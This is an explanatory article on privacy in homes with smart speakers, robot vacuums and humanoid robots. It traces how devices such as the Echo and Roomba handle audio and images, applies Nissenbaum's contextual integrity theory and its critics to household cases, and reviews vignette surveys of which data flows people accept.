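# Privacy norms for always-sensing home robots and voice assistants

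## What home robots and voice assistants sense, and who receives it

Home robots and voice assistants use cameras, microphones and other sensors to respond to the people around them. A home robot moves or acts in the home. Robot vacuums are the most familiar kind, and humanoid helpers are the newest. A voice assistant, such as a smart speaker or smart display, stays in one place and waits for speech or some other event in the room. Both are always-sensing, meaning that at least one sensor stays active so the device can react, whether or not it stores or sends anything. Privacy norms are the shared expectations about who may learn what from these sensors, and on what conditions. These norms are unsettled, partly because the devices are recent and partly because much of the processing happens on company computers outside the home.

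A hypothetical flat has a Roomba robot vacuum, made by the American company iRobot, and an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. The owner is the adult who bought both devices, registered them in her name and controls the accounts. Her young son, a friend staying for the weekend and a cleaner are bystanders, people the devices sense but who control neither one. On Friday afternoon, the friend asks Alexa for the weather in Austin while the cleaner talks on the phone nearby. Soon after, the vacuum comes up against a sock next to the cleaner's feet.

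### The path of a sentence

An Echo's microphones are on before anyone speaks to it. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, the spoken phrase that starts a recording. By default, it stores and sends no audio until it detects a match or someone presses a button. The audio sent to Amazon begins a fraction of a second before the wake word, so the Echo must hold the most recent sound in a temporary buffer that it keeps overwriting. Amazon's claim that the device stores no audio evidently excludes this buffer.

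When the device detects a match, it turns on a blue light and sends the recording to Amazon's cloud, meaning computers in the company's data centres. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, more powerful software there checks the audio for the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds none. This second check is meant to catch misactivations, which are recordings that start because the device mistook another sound, such as the name Alex or a voice on television, for its wake word. But by the time the software rejects a mistaken recording, the audio has already left the home, and the clip may still appear in the owner's Alexa history. Although Amazon designs the devices to send little background noise, some of the cleaner's phone call may be sent along with the friend's question.

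Amazon's software transcribes a spoken request to Alexa, interprets it and returns an answer. If an outside company's app (which Amazon calls a "skill") handles the request, its developer may receive the transcript but not the recording. The audio stream closes when the software classifies the exchange as finished. That classification matters more on Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, because joining it switches on Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without the wake word. Amazon concedes that the software sometimes mistakes a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

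The recording and the transcript are then saved in the owner's account, where she can play back her friend's question or delete it. She can set both to expire after 3 or 18 months. She can also tell Amazon not to save recordings, but the transcript remains for 30 days after the last request in that conversation.

Amazon trains its machine-learning models on customers' Alexa requests, and people review what the company calls an extremely small sample of them. This review is a form of data annotation, in which a person checks or labels data so that a model can learn from it. Amazon gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston.

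Deletion removes recordings and transcripts from Amazon's cloud, but it may not remove data held by a skill's developer or copies that Amazon has separated from the account. Amazon may also keep the systems it trained on the data.

### The path of an image

A Roomba can steer around an obstacle, such as a sock, without keeping a picture of it. iRobot's *What is Obstacle Image Review opt-in?* describes the owner's separate choice to keep pictures. If the owner agrees, the robot photographs the obstacle and the area around it, which can include the feet of someone nearby, such as a house cleaner. iRobot's servers store the picture encrypted, and anyone who can log in to the owner's account can view it in the app. The company says its staff cannot view it, and the servers delete it after 30 days.

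But if the owner contributes the picture to iRobot's image database, iRobot can view it and the 30-day limit no longer applies. Software that recognises socks and cables needs labelled examples, and the people who label them see whatever else the camera caught. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) showed this for robots on trial in testers' homes.

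Other makers handle obstacle photos differently. Roborock's *Trust Center* (2026) states that a photo stays on the robot and passes through the cloud only while the owner is looking at it, and that the Chinese company trains its recognition software in simulated homes. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by an Australian consumer group, describes the policy of Ecovacs, another large maker. When the robot photographs an object it cannot identify, the app asks the user for permission to share the picture, and if the company's own AI also fails, employees of affiliates in China look at it. The policy adds that the robot blurs areas where it detects a human body. Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) pointed out that the policy also allowed Ecovacs to keep photos and voice recordings that a user had deleted in the app.

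These are the companies' own descriptions of their products, which are weaker evidence than measurements. In all of them, the company puts its question to the person who holds the app and not to the cleaner.

### What "always listening" can mean

People use "always-sensing" to mean sensing, recording or transmitting, and a device can do any one of these without the others. An idle Echo senses but records nothing outside its buffer. A Roborock vacuum with a photo of an obstacle in its memory has recorded without transmitting. An Echo that detects people by ultrasound analyses the reflected sound on the device and sends Amazon only a signal that someone is near, so information leaves the home but audio does not.

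Devices can also store data that they have not sent. When an Echo loses its internet connection, it can still carry out a few commands, such as switching on a light, and it uploads the recordings once the connection returns. The security study *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) found that one consumer robot sent its location to the manufacturer without encryption. The robot also stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of logs, maps, camera images and crash files, most of which would not have shown up in its network traffic.

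Which remedy works depends on whether the concern is sensing, storage or upload. The Echo's microphone button stops all three by cutting power to the microphones, and a guest can press it as easily as the owner can. Deleting a recording leaves the sensor running. Refusing an upload leaves the file on the device, where a housemate or a later buyer of the robot could find it.

### What each sensor reveals

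A camera captures faces, bodies, belongings and whatever is on paper or on a screen. A device can also send information drawn from the camera without sending a picture. Echo displays detect on the device whether someone is nearby or facing the screen, and report these events to Amazon. If the owner sets up a visual ID, the software also converts her face into a set of numbers it can use to recognise her again.

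Microphones pick up who is speaking as well as what is said. When someone creates a voice ID, Amazon builds an acoustic model of their voice and stores the model in the cloud. Owners can also set an Echo to react to sounds other than speech, such as snoring or coughing, which it detects without sending audio.

Depth sensors measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. Lidar, the most common type on the better vacuums, uses a laser. Depth readings are usually less revealing than a photograph, but *SoK* (2026), a review of research on robot security, describes an attack in which Sami and colleagues turned a vacuum's lidar into a microphone. Speech makes nearby objects vibrate, which changes the reflected laser light, and from those changes the researchers could infer spoken digits and what was playing in the room. The attack requires access to the sensor's raw readings, so the risk comes more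 from intruders than from ordinary use.

A robot builds a floor map from these measurements. iRobot's privacy policy (2024) lists the floor plan, room names, flooring type, and the existence and type of objects among the data the company may collect. A stranger can learn more from a room labelled "nursery" than from its bare outline. Humanoids can map in finer detail. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree produced three-dimensional maps accurate to the millimetre and tracked its own movement to less than a centimetre. Such a map can still be harmful without photographs. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) observes that most privacy research on robots has protected raw images, while robots routinely pass on structured descriptions of the objects in a room, including their shape and position.

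The usage log is the least conspicuous source. Its times and settings show when people get up, go out and go to bed, even though it holds no voices or pictures. Amazon may receive a thermostat's new setting even when someone turns the dial by hand. If an owner has the detailed history deleted automatically, a summary may still remain, for instance that a certain light is often on in the evening.

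### What a body adds

*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, November 2026) describes a video from 1X, which makes the household humanoid NEO. In the video, a defective NEO head on a shelf chooses a film and starts it on the television in response to a spoken request. The head has cameras, microphones, speakers and an internet connection, so it can work as a smart display on its own. Compared with devices that people already own, a humanoid adds legs, hands and a companionable manner.

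A fixed camera covers only the space in front of it, so anyone who knows where it is can avoid it. A robot carries its camera from room to room and records familiar places from new angles. A robot vacuum, for example, can see under a bed. Most participants in the interview study *Is it always watching?* (2025) did not raise movement as a worry, though a few described situations in which it would make other risks worse.

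Robots need to sense more to behave socially. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a paper on robots with animal-like behaviour, acknowledges that the sensing that lets a robot adapt to people also takes in more information, and more sensitive information, especially if the robot builds up experience over months. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports that NEO is supposed to recognise when someone is addressing it and to remember earlier conversations. Judging from context whether a remark was meant for the robot probably takes much more analysis of a conversation than matching one wake word, which takes very little.

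A robot with hands can sense things that people have put away. A robot that tidies clothes, for example, has to open drawers that a camera could not otherwise see into. NEO's hands also measure touch and force, according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026).

### Who receives the data

Members of the household can receive what a device senses. Amazon's Live View lets them watch through an Echo's camera while they are out, and it is on by default on some models. Drop In lets a person with permission hear the room through the device without anyone answering, although a tone and a light signal the connection. The owner in the example could look in on the cleaner this way. The cleaner would see the light if she was facing the device, but she might not know what it meant.

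The next recipients are the manufacturer and the contractors that store data, label it or provide customer service. Remote operators get a more intimate view, since they see through a robot's cameras while steering it. 1X plans for its staff to do this when NEO does not know a chore. Skill developers receive the content of requests, and on Alexa+ Amazon may add details from earlier conversations. In one of its examples, Amazon tells a music service about a customer's interest in snorkelling so that the service can compile a holiday playlist.

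Advertisers mostly benefit from the data without receiving it. Someone who asks Alexa for recipe ideas may later get ads for cooking utensils, unless the owner has turned off interest-based advertising. Umar Iqbal, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, has studied how Amazon infers such interests from how people use their speakers, WashU reports. iRobot promises never to sell personal information, but its policy lets the company transfer data when it sells the business or its assets. This clause matters more since iRobot's bankruptcy, which Fortune (2025) mentions.

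Police and courts can demand the data a company holds, and both iRobot and Roborock make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who fears that officers with a warrant could order an operator to search a home with the resident's own robot. This is speculation rather than a reported case, but the risk would be new, because a robot with hands could gather fresh evidence, while a speaker's maker could only hand over old recordings. Intruders can also gain access without anyone's permission, and another Fortune headline concerns a man who did so by accident with thousands of robot vacuums.

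### What is on sale in late 2026

Smart speakers and robot vacuums are ordinary consumer goods. Of the 12 vacuums in a recent CHOICE review, 11 mapped the home, and some newer models let the owner watch live video from the vacuum. Amazon offers Alexa+ on all compatible devices, but so far only in English.

Household humanoids have barely arrived. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports the company's claim that the first year's 10,000 units sold out within five days, and puts the first deliveries to private customers at the end of 2026. It is unclear whether these deliveries have begun. An investors' profile, Contrary Research's *1X*, refers to initial consumer deployments, but Koetsier still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November. In July, Vargas judged that NEO still lacked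 the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

Overall sales figures for humanoid robots are a poor guide to home use. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that at most a few thousand of them do any work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites his estimate and adds that most of the others went into entertainment.

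## When a flow of household information is appropriate

When a vacuum photographs the cleaner's feet, whether it matters depends on who sees the picture and on what terms. Contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech has developed since 2004, builds on this observation. Nissenbaum holds that people mostly accept that information about them will flow, but want it to flow appropriately, in line with the norms of the social context it comes from. Hers has become the dominant academic theory of privacy, as the American law professor Diamantis concedes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), which attacks it.

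### The five parameters and the two-stage test

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) sought to explain why surveillance in public places troubles people even though they are already in plain view. Theories that divided information into public and private could not explain this well. She built hers on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life has its own rules for distributing what people value in it, so money, for instance, should not buy a court's verdict. Information has such rules too. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist, but not to mention it at a dinner party.

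A context, in this theory, is a structured social setting such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2009), which the American university consortium Internet2 excerpts at length, describes the norms for information in a context by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
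- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Consent is only one example; others include confidentiality, need, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity (you tell me and I tell you), and Nissenbaum thinks the list is probably infinite. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that a description of a flow is ambiguous unless it gives all five parameters and states each person's role. They argue that data brokers have defended their dossiers for decades by saying only that the information came from public records, which specifies just one parameter.

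Nissenbaum's procedure for judging a new practice has nine steps in two stages. In the comparison stage, an analyst describes the flows that the practice creates, identifies the context and looks for departures from its established norms. Any departure counts as a prima facie violation, which means it is presumed to be a breach until it has been evaluated. In the evaluative stage, the analyst asks how the practice affects people, including their freedom and the balance of power between them, and then whether it serves or damages the purposes of the context. The analyst then recommends for or against the practice.

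Nissenbaum added the evaluative stage because comparison alone is, in her word, conservative and would flag every innovation, good or bad. She presumes in favour of existing norms, but a new practice can overcome that presumption if its defenders show that it is morally better. Researchers often omit this stage. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, found that most studies in their field describe flows and norms without evaluating them, and *Position* (2025) makes a similar complaint about research on language models.

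### A diagnosis at the kitchen table

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical flat buys a humanoid robot. At the kitchen table, her friend tells her that he has epilepsy and that his employer does not know. The robot is stacking plates beside them with its microphones on, and it uploads what they say. The conversation therefore produces two flows of information, one from the friend to the owner and another through the robot's upload.

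| Parameter | The friend tells the owner | The robot uploads the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The friend | The friend |
| Sender | The friend | The owner's robot |
| Recipient | The owner, as his friend | The manufacturer, as a supplier |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis and a recording of his voice |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Under terms the owner accepted at set-up |

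Only the subject stays exactly the same, so the upload is a prima facie violation. Whether it is an actual violation depends on details that can be varied one at a time.

**Recipient.** If the robot analyses the sound on its own hardware and overwrites it within seconds, it is doubtful that anyone has received anything, so there is little to object to under the theory. If the robot sends the diagnosis to the friend's employer, it breaks his confidence. He may lose his job, and the disclosure does nothing for the friendship in which he spoke. It therefore fails both stages of the theory's test. If he has a seizure and the robot gives the diagnosis to a paramedic, this also departs from the terms on which he spoke, because he told only the owner. But the paramedic needs the information to treat him. Nissenbaum reasons similarly about doctors who must report certain diseases to public health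 officials. She accepts this exception to confidentiality because it supports the values of health care itself, and she denies that it simply trades the patient's interests for other people's. The paramedic case arguably involves no breach, since friends already expect each other to speak up in an emergency.

**Purpose** is missing from the list of five, and Kumar and colleagues note Nissenbaum's admission that her early work did not explain well where it belongs. Some researchers treat it as part of the transmission principle, while Kumar and colleagues attach it to the context. In either place, it can change whether a flow is appropriate even when the recipient stays the same. If the owner asks the robot to remind her on Monday to ask how her friend is, the manufacturer's computers have to process her sentence to do so, and the flow serves the friendship. If the company uses the sentence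 to choose advertisements, ads for epilepsy drugs may appear on a screen that the friend's colleagues see when they visit. It is hard to see how this serves any purpose of friendship. Keeping the sentence to improve speech recognition is harder to judge. It benefits future users, including people whose speech the software now handles badly, but the friend bears the risk that a stranger will hear him.

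The owner consented to the manufacturer's terms, but the friend who told her about his epilepsy in confidence did not. It would have been wrong for her to phone the company and tell it about his epilepsy, and accepting its terms does not change that. If he agrees himself, the transmission principle changes and there may no longer be a breach, though only for what he agreed to. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their method with interviews of 54 people about fitness trackers. One interviewee would give the data to a doctor who asked but did not want the doctor to get it from the tracker company, even for the patient's own good, although the information and the final recipient would be the same. A guest may also agree more out of politeness to his host than because he wants to let a company listen.

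**Retention.** People talking at a kitchen table expect their words to be kept only in memory. Another tracker wearer was more comfortable with a doctor knowing the data than with having it in a file. Kumar and colleagues use the term "ephemerality" for the condition that data not be kept. Even if nobody new learns the diagnosis today, storing it means that a later partner of the owner, or a thief with her password, can find it next year. The Monday reminder might justify keeping one sentence until Monday, but not keeping it longer or keeping the rest of the evening's conversation.

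### Why homes strain the theory

The example was easy partly because almost everyone knows what it means to tell a friend something in confidence. Much of what happens at home has no such clear label. *Privacy in Context* gives courtrooms and polling stations as contexts that people have defined in great detail, but nobody has done this for a kitchen. The same kitchen may be the cleaner's workplace in the morning, a place for a nurse to change a dressing at noon, and where the family eats with guests in the evening. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating a context as a place, because it consists of the roles, activities and purposes of the people involved. The norms in a kitchen can therefore change without anyone moving, and more than one set can apply at once.

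A visiting nurse who tells a resident's doctor "She fell again last night" is doing the job. A cleaner who tells the doctor the same thing may be overstepping, and the resident may feel betrayed if a dinner guest does. A device that applies one privacy setting to all speech in the kitchen cannot account for these differences.

Social media have already caused similar trouble. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, observes that they blur the boundaries between friendship, work and public debate, which confuses people about which norms apply. He adds that consulting existing norms cannot settle whether we should want technologies to blur these boundaries. Connected devices raise the same question about the home. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study with older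 adults, describes voice-controlled devices as connecting a personal indoor setting to an environment that people anywhere can reach and observe.

A robot's role is also hard to define. It is a recipient when the friend asks it to fetch his tablets, a sender when it reminds the owner about him, and a channel when she speaks to her son through it from the office. These differences matter because the theory attaches duties to roles. Engelmann and Nissenbaum want regulators to hold companies to the duties of the roles they act in, as the law already does with lawyers and teachers. For a robot that gives an elderly man his pills, this could mean the same duty of confidence as a nurse. But the robot also reports faults to its maker, and the man's daughter may have bought it to check on him, so the company, the daughter and the father have reason to describe its role differently.

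Flows within the household can be the hardest to judge. Suppose the owner's son asks the robot what the adults were talking about, and they were discussing a relative's illness. Whether the robot should answer may depend on the family, since some families keep illness from children and others make a point of telling them. Such norms may be unique to one household, and its members may never have said them aloud, so an engineer has nowhere to look them up.

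Inference adds flows that have no obvious sender. A robot could infer the friend's diagnosis from his pill box and the way he moves, without anyone mentioning it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that this undermines rules that protect only certain sensitive types of information, since software may derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. They also think that AI developers often exaggerate what software can infer. In one study they criticise, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how a person walked, then used the walk to infer the person's emotions, so errors in the first step could carry into the second. Wrong inferences can also hurt people. If the robot logs the friend's unsteadiness as drunkenness, he may never learn of the false record. Engelmann and Nissenbaum propose regulating the recipients, conditions and uses of information as well as its type. This would help in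 the kitchen, because a rule that the robot's maker may not pass on anything about guests doesn't require predicting what software might infer about them.

### Control, seclusion and Calo's three threats

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy as a person's right to decide how much of their thoughts and feelings to share with others. The legal philosopher Charles Fried later defined it as our control over information about ourselves. Shmatikov quotes both definitions as background to Nissenbaum's in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

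The control account is attractive because it makes the friend's wishes decisive. He does not have to show that any norm protects his diagnosis, and it doesn't matter what most households would tolerate. The account also gives clear verdicts. Diamantis points out that a judge who applies a consent-based theory can condemn a company's undisclosed practice at once, while one who applies contextual integrity still has to weigh values. In the kitchen-table case, the upload is wrong on this account because nobody asked the friend.

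Critics usually reply that consent in practice means clicking on terms that nobody reads. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies would not help enough, because the consent model assumes that people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they agree. A defender of control can accept this and conclude that companies rarely obtain real consent, so the law should demand more of them. That answer works well in a home with one resident and one device, but less well when a device records its owner talking with a friend. The owner may want to keep a record of what she said and the friend may want it deleted, but each recording contains both of them. It is difficult to decide whose control prevails without some norm about what friends owe each other.

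The seclusion account is also concerned with intrusion. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defined privacy as a limit on others' access to a person, whether through information, attention or physical closeness. Contextual integrity leaves out attention and closeness. Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, argues that most robot ethicists leave them out too. A houseguest who will not leave invades our privacy without learning anything new about us. Coggins thinks a robot that starts conversations when we want to be alone intrudes in a similar way, even if it gathers no data.

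Coggins cites a newspaper report about KISMET, a robot head at MIT that imitated facial expressions. Graduate students who worked near it late at night hung a curtain between themselves and the robot because its gaze distracted them, even though they knew how such machines worked. This is one anecdote about an unusual workplace, so it cannot show how often people react this way or whether they get used to it. But it does show why a robot could be unwelcome in a bedroom even if it were entirely offline, a problem that an analysis of information flows alone would miss.

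In a 2007 essay for Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, Nissenbaum presented contextual integrity as a way to evaluate transfers of personal information and expressly did not offer it as a full definition of privacy. Seclusion, the ideal of the home as a protected space, therefore covers harms that the theory was never meant to address. But seclusion is a poor replacement for the theory because people inside the same home also need privacy from each other. It does little for a cleaner, or for a teenager whose parents can watch through the robot's cameras.

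Ryan Calo, an American law professor, drew on both ways of thinking in the essay *Robots and Privacy*. Calo distinguished three threats. Robots make surveillance more powerful because they can carry sensors to places that were hard to watch before. They give outsiders new access to the home, including hackers who take over a robot and police who demand its records. They also have social meaning, because people respond to a machine that looks or talks like a person somewhat as they would to a person. This can spoil solitude and lead people to confide in the machine, and the way they treat it may reveal things about them that they would not put into words.

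Contextual integrity deals well with surveillance and most kinds of access, since both end with someone receiving information. It deals less well with social meaning. Suppose the friend cannot sleep and tells the robot at two in the morning how frightened he is. He is formally a willing sender, but he may have spoken because the robot nodded and sounded kind, and he may have assumed a confidentiality that the company never promised. An analyst can describe this mismatch as a difference between his transmission principle and the company's, but needs Calo's point about how people respond to robots to explain why he spoke. That point also suggests making the robot less companionable, a remedy that does not involve data.

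### Norms that are missing, unjust or badly obeyed

People have had little time to form norms about household humanoids. In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) argues that contextual integrity therefore fails for any technology that upsets the norms and values of its context. Without settled norms, the analyst has to borrow some from a similar context, and the choice of context can decide the result. Nissenbaum compared web search with a library, where librarians keep borrowers' records confidential. Prégent replies that newspapers and television are also public stores of knowledge, and that a comparison with them would have been much more favorable to search companies. Even if the analyst chooses the library, the norms could come from the librarians' code or from the Patriot Act, the 2001 American security law that gave the government access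 to records.

What people expect of a home robot also depends on what they compare it to. Someone who compares a humanoid to a live-in carer will expect discretion, while someone who compares it to a security camera will expect it to record. A manufacturer may prefer to call it an appliance that needs diagnostics. Participants in *Is it always watching?* understood home robots through smart speakers and chatbots, which suggests that people will make their own comparisons.

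*Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2024) takes the opposite view, that new technologies mostly enter contexts people have long regulated. Mussgnug quotes an old joke by the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn that robbing someone with a scalpel does not make the robbery a problem of medical ethics. Developers who treat these contexts as unexplored moral ground, Mussgnug argues, give themselves an excuse to ignore the existing rules. For example, companies that offer mental health chatbots have shared users' data for marketing, although therapists have long had a duty of confidentiality.

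Mussgnug is right about conversations at the kitchen table. People kept each other's confidences long before there were robots, and a robot's presence is no reason to stop. Prégent's argument is compatible with this, since it allows comparisons between old and new practices within the same context. But the argument does apply to information that no human visitor ever collected. There is no inherited norm about who may receive a millimetre-accurate map of a bedroom or a four-year log of when the lights went off. Comparing the map to a floor plan, or the log to a neighbour's impression of one's habits, is the kind of loose comparison that Prégent distrusts.

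Where norms exist, they may be bad. Van de Poel points out that a norm can survive because it suits powerful people, and that a technology can deepen an injustice without breaching any norm. If employers already expect to check on their cleaners, for example, an analyst may see a robot that reports when the cleaner sat down as a more efficient version of an accepted practice, and not flag it. The cleaner could reasonably disagree, because the robot leaves them no unobserved time during the day.

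Norms can also drift towards whatever companies sell. Diamantis considers what would happen if American courts adopted contextual integrity as law. Companies can afford to keep returning to court, and can bring back a practice in slightly altered form after a loss. Once a company wins, people get used to the practice, and it becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next one. A household that has used a smart speaker for ten years may come to regard a saved transcript of a guest's question as normal. Surveys could measure this shift in attitudes, but not whether it was an improvement. Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave rather than reporting cases, and he admits that every other available theory may be worse. Consent theories have a similar weakness, since people also agree more readily to terms they have seen many times.

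Coggins and a co-author give seven reasons to doubt that engineers can avoid these disputes by building a robot that follows the norms most people hold. They start from the idea that a social norm is something people do because others expect it, which does not make it good. For example, a panel of western Europeans might teach a receptionist robot to ask visitors to uncover their faces, as is customary in many workplaces there, and the robot would then insult some Muslim women. Coggins also objects that if experts choose norms they think are good for people, and the robot then presses users to comply, the experts are being paternalistic. Even if the users end up better off, the experts have taken a decision that belonged to them.

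A home robot that protects privacy as the average person understands it might act against the wishes of the person concerned. One robot might refuse to share its owner's test results with her sister, even at the owner's request, because most people consider health information sensitive. Another might switch off its sensors in the bathroom because most people want that, even though an old woman had asked it to watch for falls there.

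The objection applies less to contextual integrity than to a crude use of it. Many norms about personal information let the person it is about decide who receives it. The norm at the kitchen table is roughly that the friend decides who else hears about his epilepsy, so a robot that follows it has to find out what he wants. A designer applies the framework crudely by substituting what most people would decide for what the friend wants. A robot that asks can still violate the norm if it asks only its owner.

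### How far the evaluative stage helps

Nissenbaum's defenders answer most of these objections by pointing to the evaluative stage, where an entrenched norm gets the benefit of the doubt but can still be rejected. Elizabeth O'Neill, who extends the theory from privacy to technological change in general, calls this a presumptive conservatism in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), and stresses that it comes with a way to re-examine existing norms and values. For the cleaner, this means asking how constant reports affect her freedom and her employer's power over her. At this stage, it is no defence that most employers in the street would do the same.

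Prégent identifies a gap in the procedure. An analyst evaluates a practice only after the comparison stage has flagged it, so if the norm is already unjust, or if someone has picked a convenient comparison, the evaluation never takes place. The obvious repair is to evaluate important flows whether or not they breach a norm. Engelmann and Nissenbaum come close to this. They accept that some flows have no governing norm, so their appropriateness may be indeterminate, but they add in a note that such flows can still be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on whether they support the purposes and values of the context. On this reading, an analyst can assess the bedroom map directly. The robot needs the map to avoid the bed, but an advertiser has no such need, and sharing the map with one does not benefit family life.

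Comparison with existing norms made the theory more definite than a general discussion of right and wrong, and an analyst who relies mainly on evaluation loses some of that definiteness. Diamantis complains that Nissenbaum lists autonomy, security, efficiency, democracy and other values without ranking them or saying how they weigh against the purposes of a context. The purposes are also open to dispute. Prégent, following the sociologist James Rule, notes that Nissenbaum takes American health care to exist for healing the sick, while someone who looked at how it runs might conclude that it values speed and profit. Nissenbaum seems to be describing health care as it ought to be, which may be the right choice, but the theory does not require it.

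These problems matter much more in some household cases than in others. People can disagree about what family life is for and still see that telling the friend's employer serves none of its purposes, and that telling the paramedic serves an urgent one. Most commercial reuse of household recordings is probably easy to judge too, because people outside the home benefit while those inside it bear the risk.

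The theory is much less useful when two purposes of the home conflict. Suppose a daughter wants her father's robot to alert her whenever he falls, but he would rather fall now and then than have her watching. A family provides both safety and the chance to be left alone. An analyst can use the five parameters to find a flow that both might accept, such as an alert without a picture, which goes to a neighbour first and which the robot deletes the next day. If the father still refuses, the purposes of the home do not settle the matter. The control account lets him decide because it is his body and his flat, and that seems the better answer for a competent adult. It would not settle the case of a father with dementia who no longer understands what the robot does.

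## Surveys that measure which data flows people accept

Applying contextual integrity to a smart speaker requires knowing what people expect of it, and guesses are unreliable when the device is new. Researchers therefore use vignette surveys, which ask large numbers of people to judge short descriptions of situations whose details are varied systematically. Five such surveys, which appeared between 2018 and 2025, cover devices that sense the home. Four are about connected household devices such as speakers, cameras and door locks, and one is about robots.

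### How to build a vignette

For the Echo in the hypothetical flat, the researcher picks a value for each of the five parameters of a flow. The sender is the Echo, the subject is its owner, the information is a voice recording, the recipient is the manufacturer, and the transmission principle is that the owner has agreed. Together, these values make one survey item, in which an Echo records its owner's voice and passes the recording to its manufacturer with her consent. Respondents rate the item on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. If the researcher then changes only the recipient, from the manufacturer to the police, the change in the average rating measures how much the recipient matters.

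Even short lists of values produce many survey items. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) listed 8 devices, 9 types of information, 8 recipients and 13 conditions, including "no condition". These give 7,488 combinations. They dropped those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, and kept 3,840.

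The survey divided its 3,840 data flows into 48 sets because no one could rate them all. Each person rated one set, in which the device and the type of information stayed the same. For example, one set contained about 80 flows that all began with a sleep monitor recording audio of its owner. The final sample was 1,731 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The whole survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. But only about 37 people rated each flow, so the averages for groups of flows are much more reliable than the score of any single flow.

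A survey can also fill in the details of each vignette at random for each respondent. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) did this for chatbot conversations, asking 300 people to judge 30 vignettes each.

Apthorpe's team kept one parameter, the subject, fixed as the device's owner. This kept the survey short but left out everyone else a device might record. The team suggested children, spouses, roommates and guests as subjects for later work.

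### Who receives the data

Apthorpe and colleagues converted the ratings to scores from −2 to 2, and most flows scored below zero. Flows to government intelligence agencies, internet service providers and the owner's social media accounts scored lowest. Flows to the owner's immediate family and other devices in the home scored highest, and "other devices" was the only recipient with a positive average when the item stated no condition. The researchers think people may distinguish between data that stays in the home and data that leaves it. If so, an owner might accept a sensor sending her location to her phone but object to the phone then sending it to a company.

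In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,738 people about voice assistants, which about half of them used. They wrote 120 scenarios covering 15 types of data, and each person answered 24 of them. In one scenario, respondents imagined playing music through an assistant and rated how acceptable it would be for a partner, a neighbour, a visitor and others to learn which songs they play most.

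The researchers excluded neutral answers and used a regression to estimate how each detail changed the odds of acceptance. The odds are the number of people who accept a flow divided by the number who reject it. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If one person in ten accepts a flow to a visitor, the odds are 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 26 raises them to 26 to 9, or about 74% acceptance.

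Abdi and colleagues found that the odds of people accepting a data flow were roughly 26 times as high when the recipient was a partner as when it was visitors in general. The odds were about three times as high for a housekeeper, and neighbours did not differ detectably from visitors. Despite the higher odds for a housekeeper, 72% of the non-neutral judgments about that recipient were unfavourable.

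Among companies, relevance to the task mattered most. People tended to accept sending their emails to a skill that reads emails aloud, but not to a music skill. They judged 80% of flows to irrelevant skills unacceptable, and 86% of flows to advertising agencies. They found flows to the company behind the assistant no more acceptable than flows to law enforcement. This comparison somewhat favors law enforcement, because most of the scenarios gave police a reason for wanting the data, such as investigating a crime.

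A third survey dealt only with people whom a resident might meet in person. He, Reitinger and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes*, recruited 1,992 Americans who owned the kind of device they would be answering questions about. Each respondent imagined being the main user of a smart home and rated their comfort with sharing one type of data with one of 11 recipients. The researchers used neighbours as the baseline:

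| Recipient | Odds of comfort, compared with a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Spouse or partner | 27 times |
| Child aged 12 | 12 times |
| Roommate | 11 times |
| In-home caretaker | 6.6 times |
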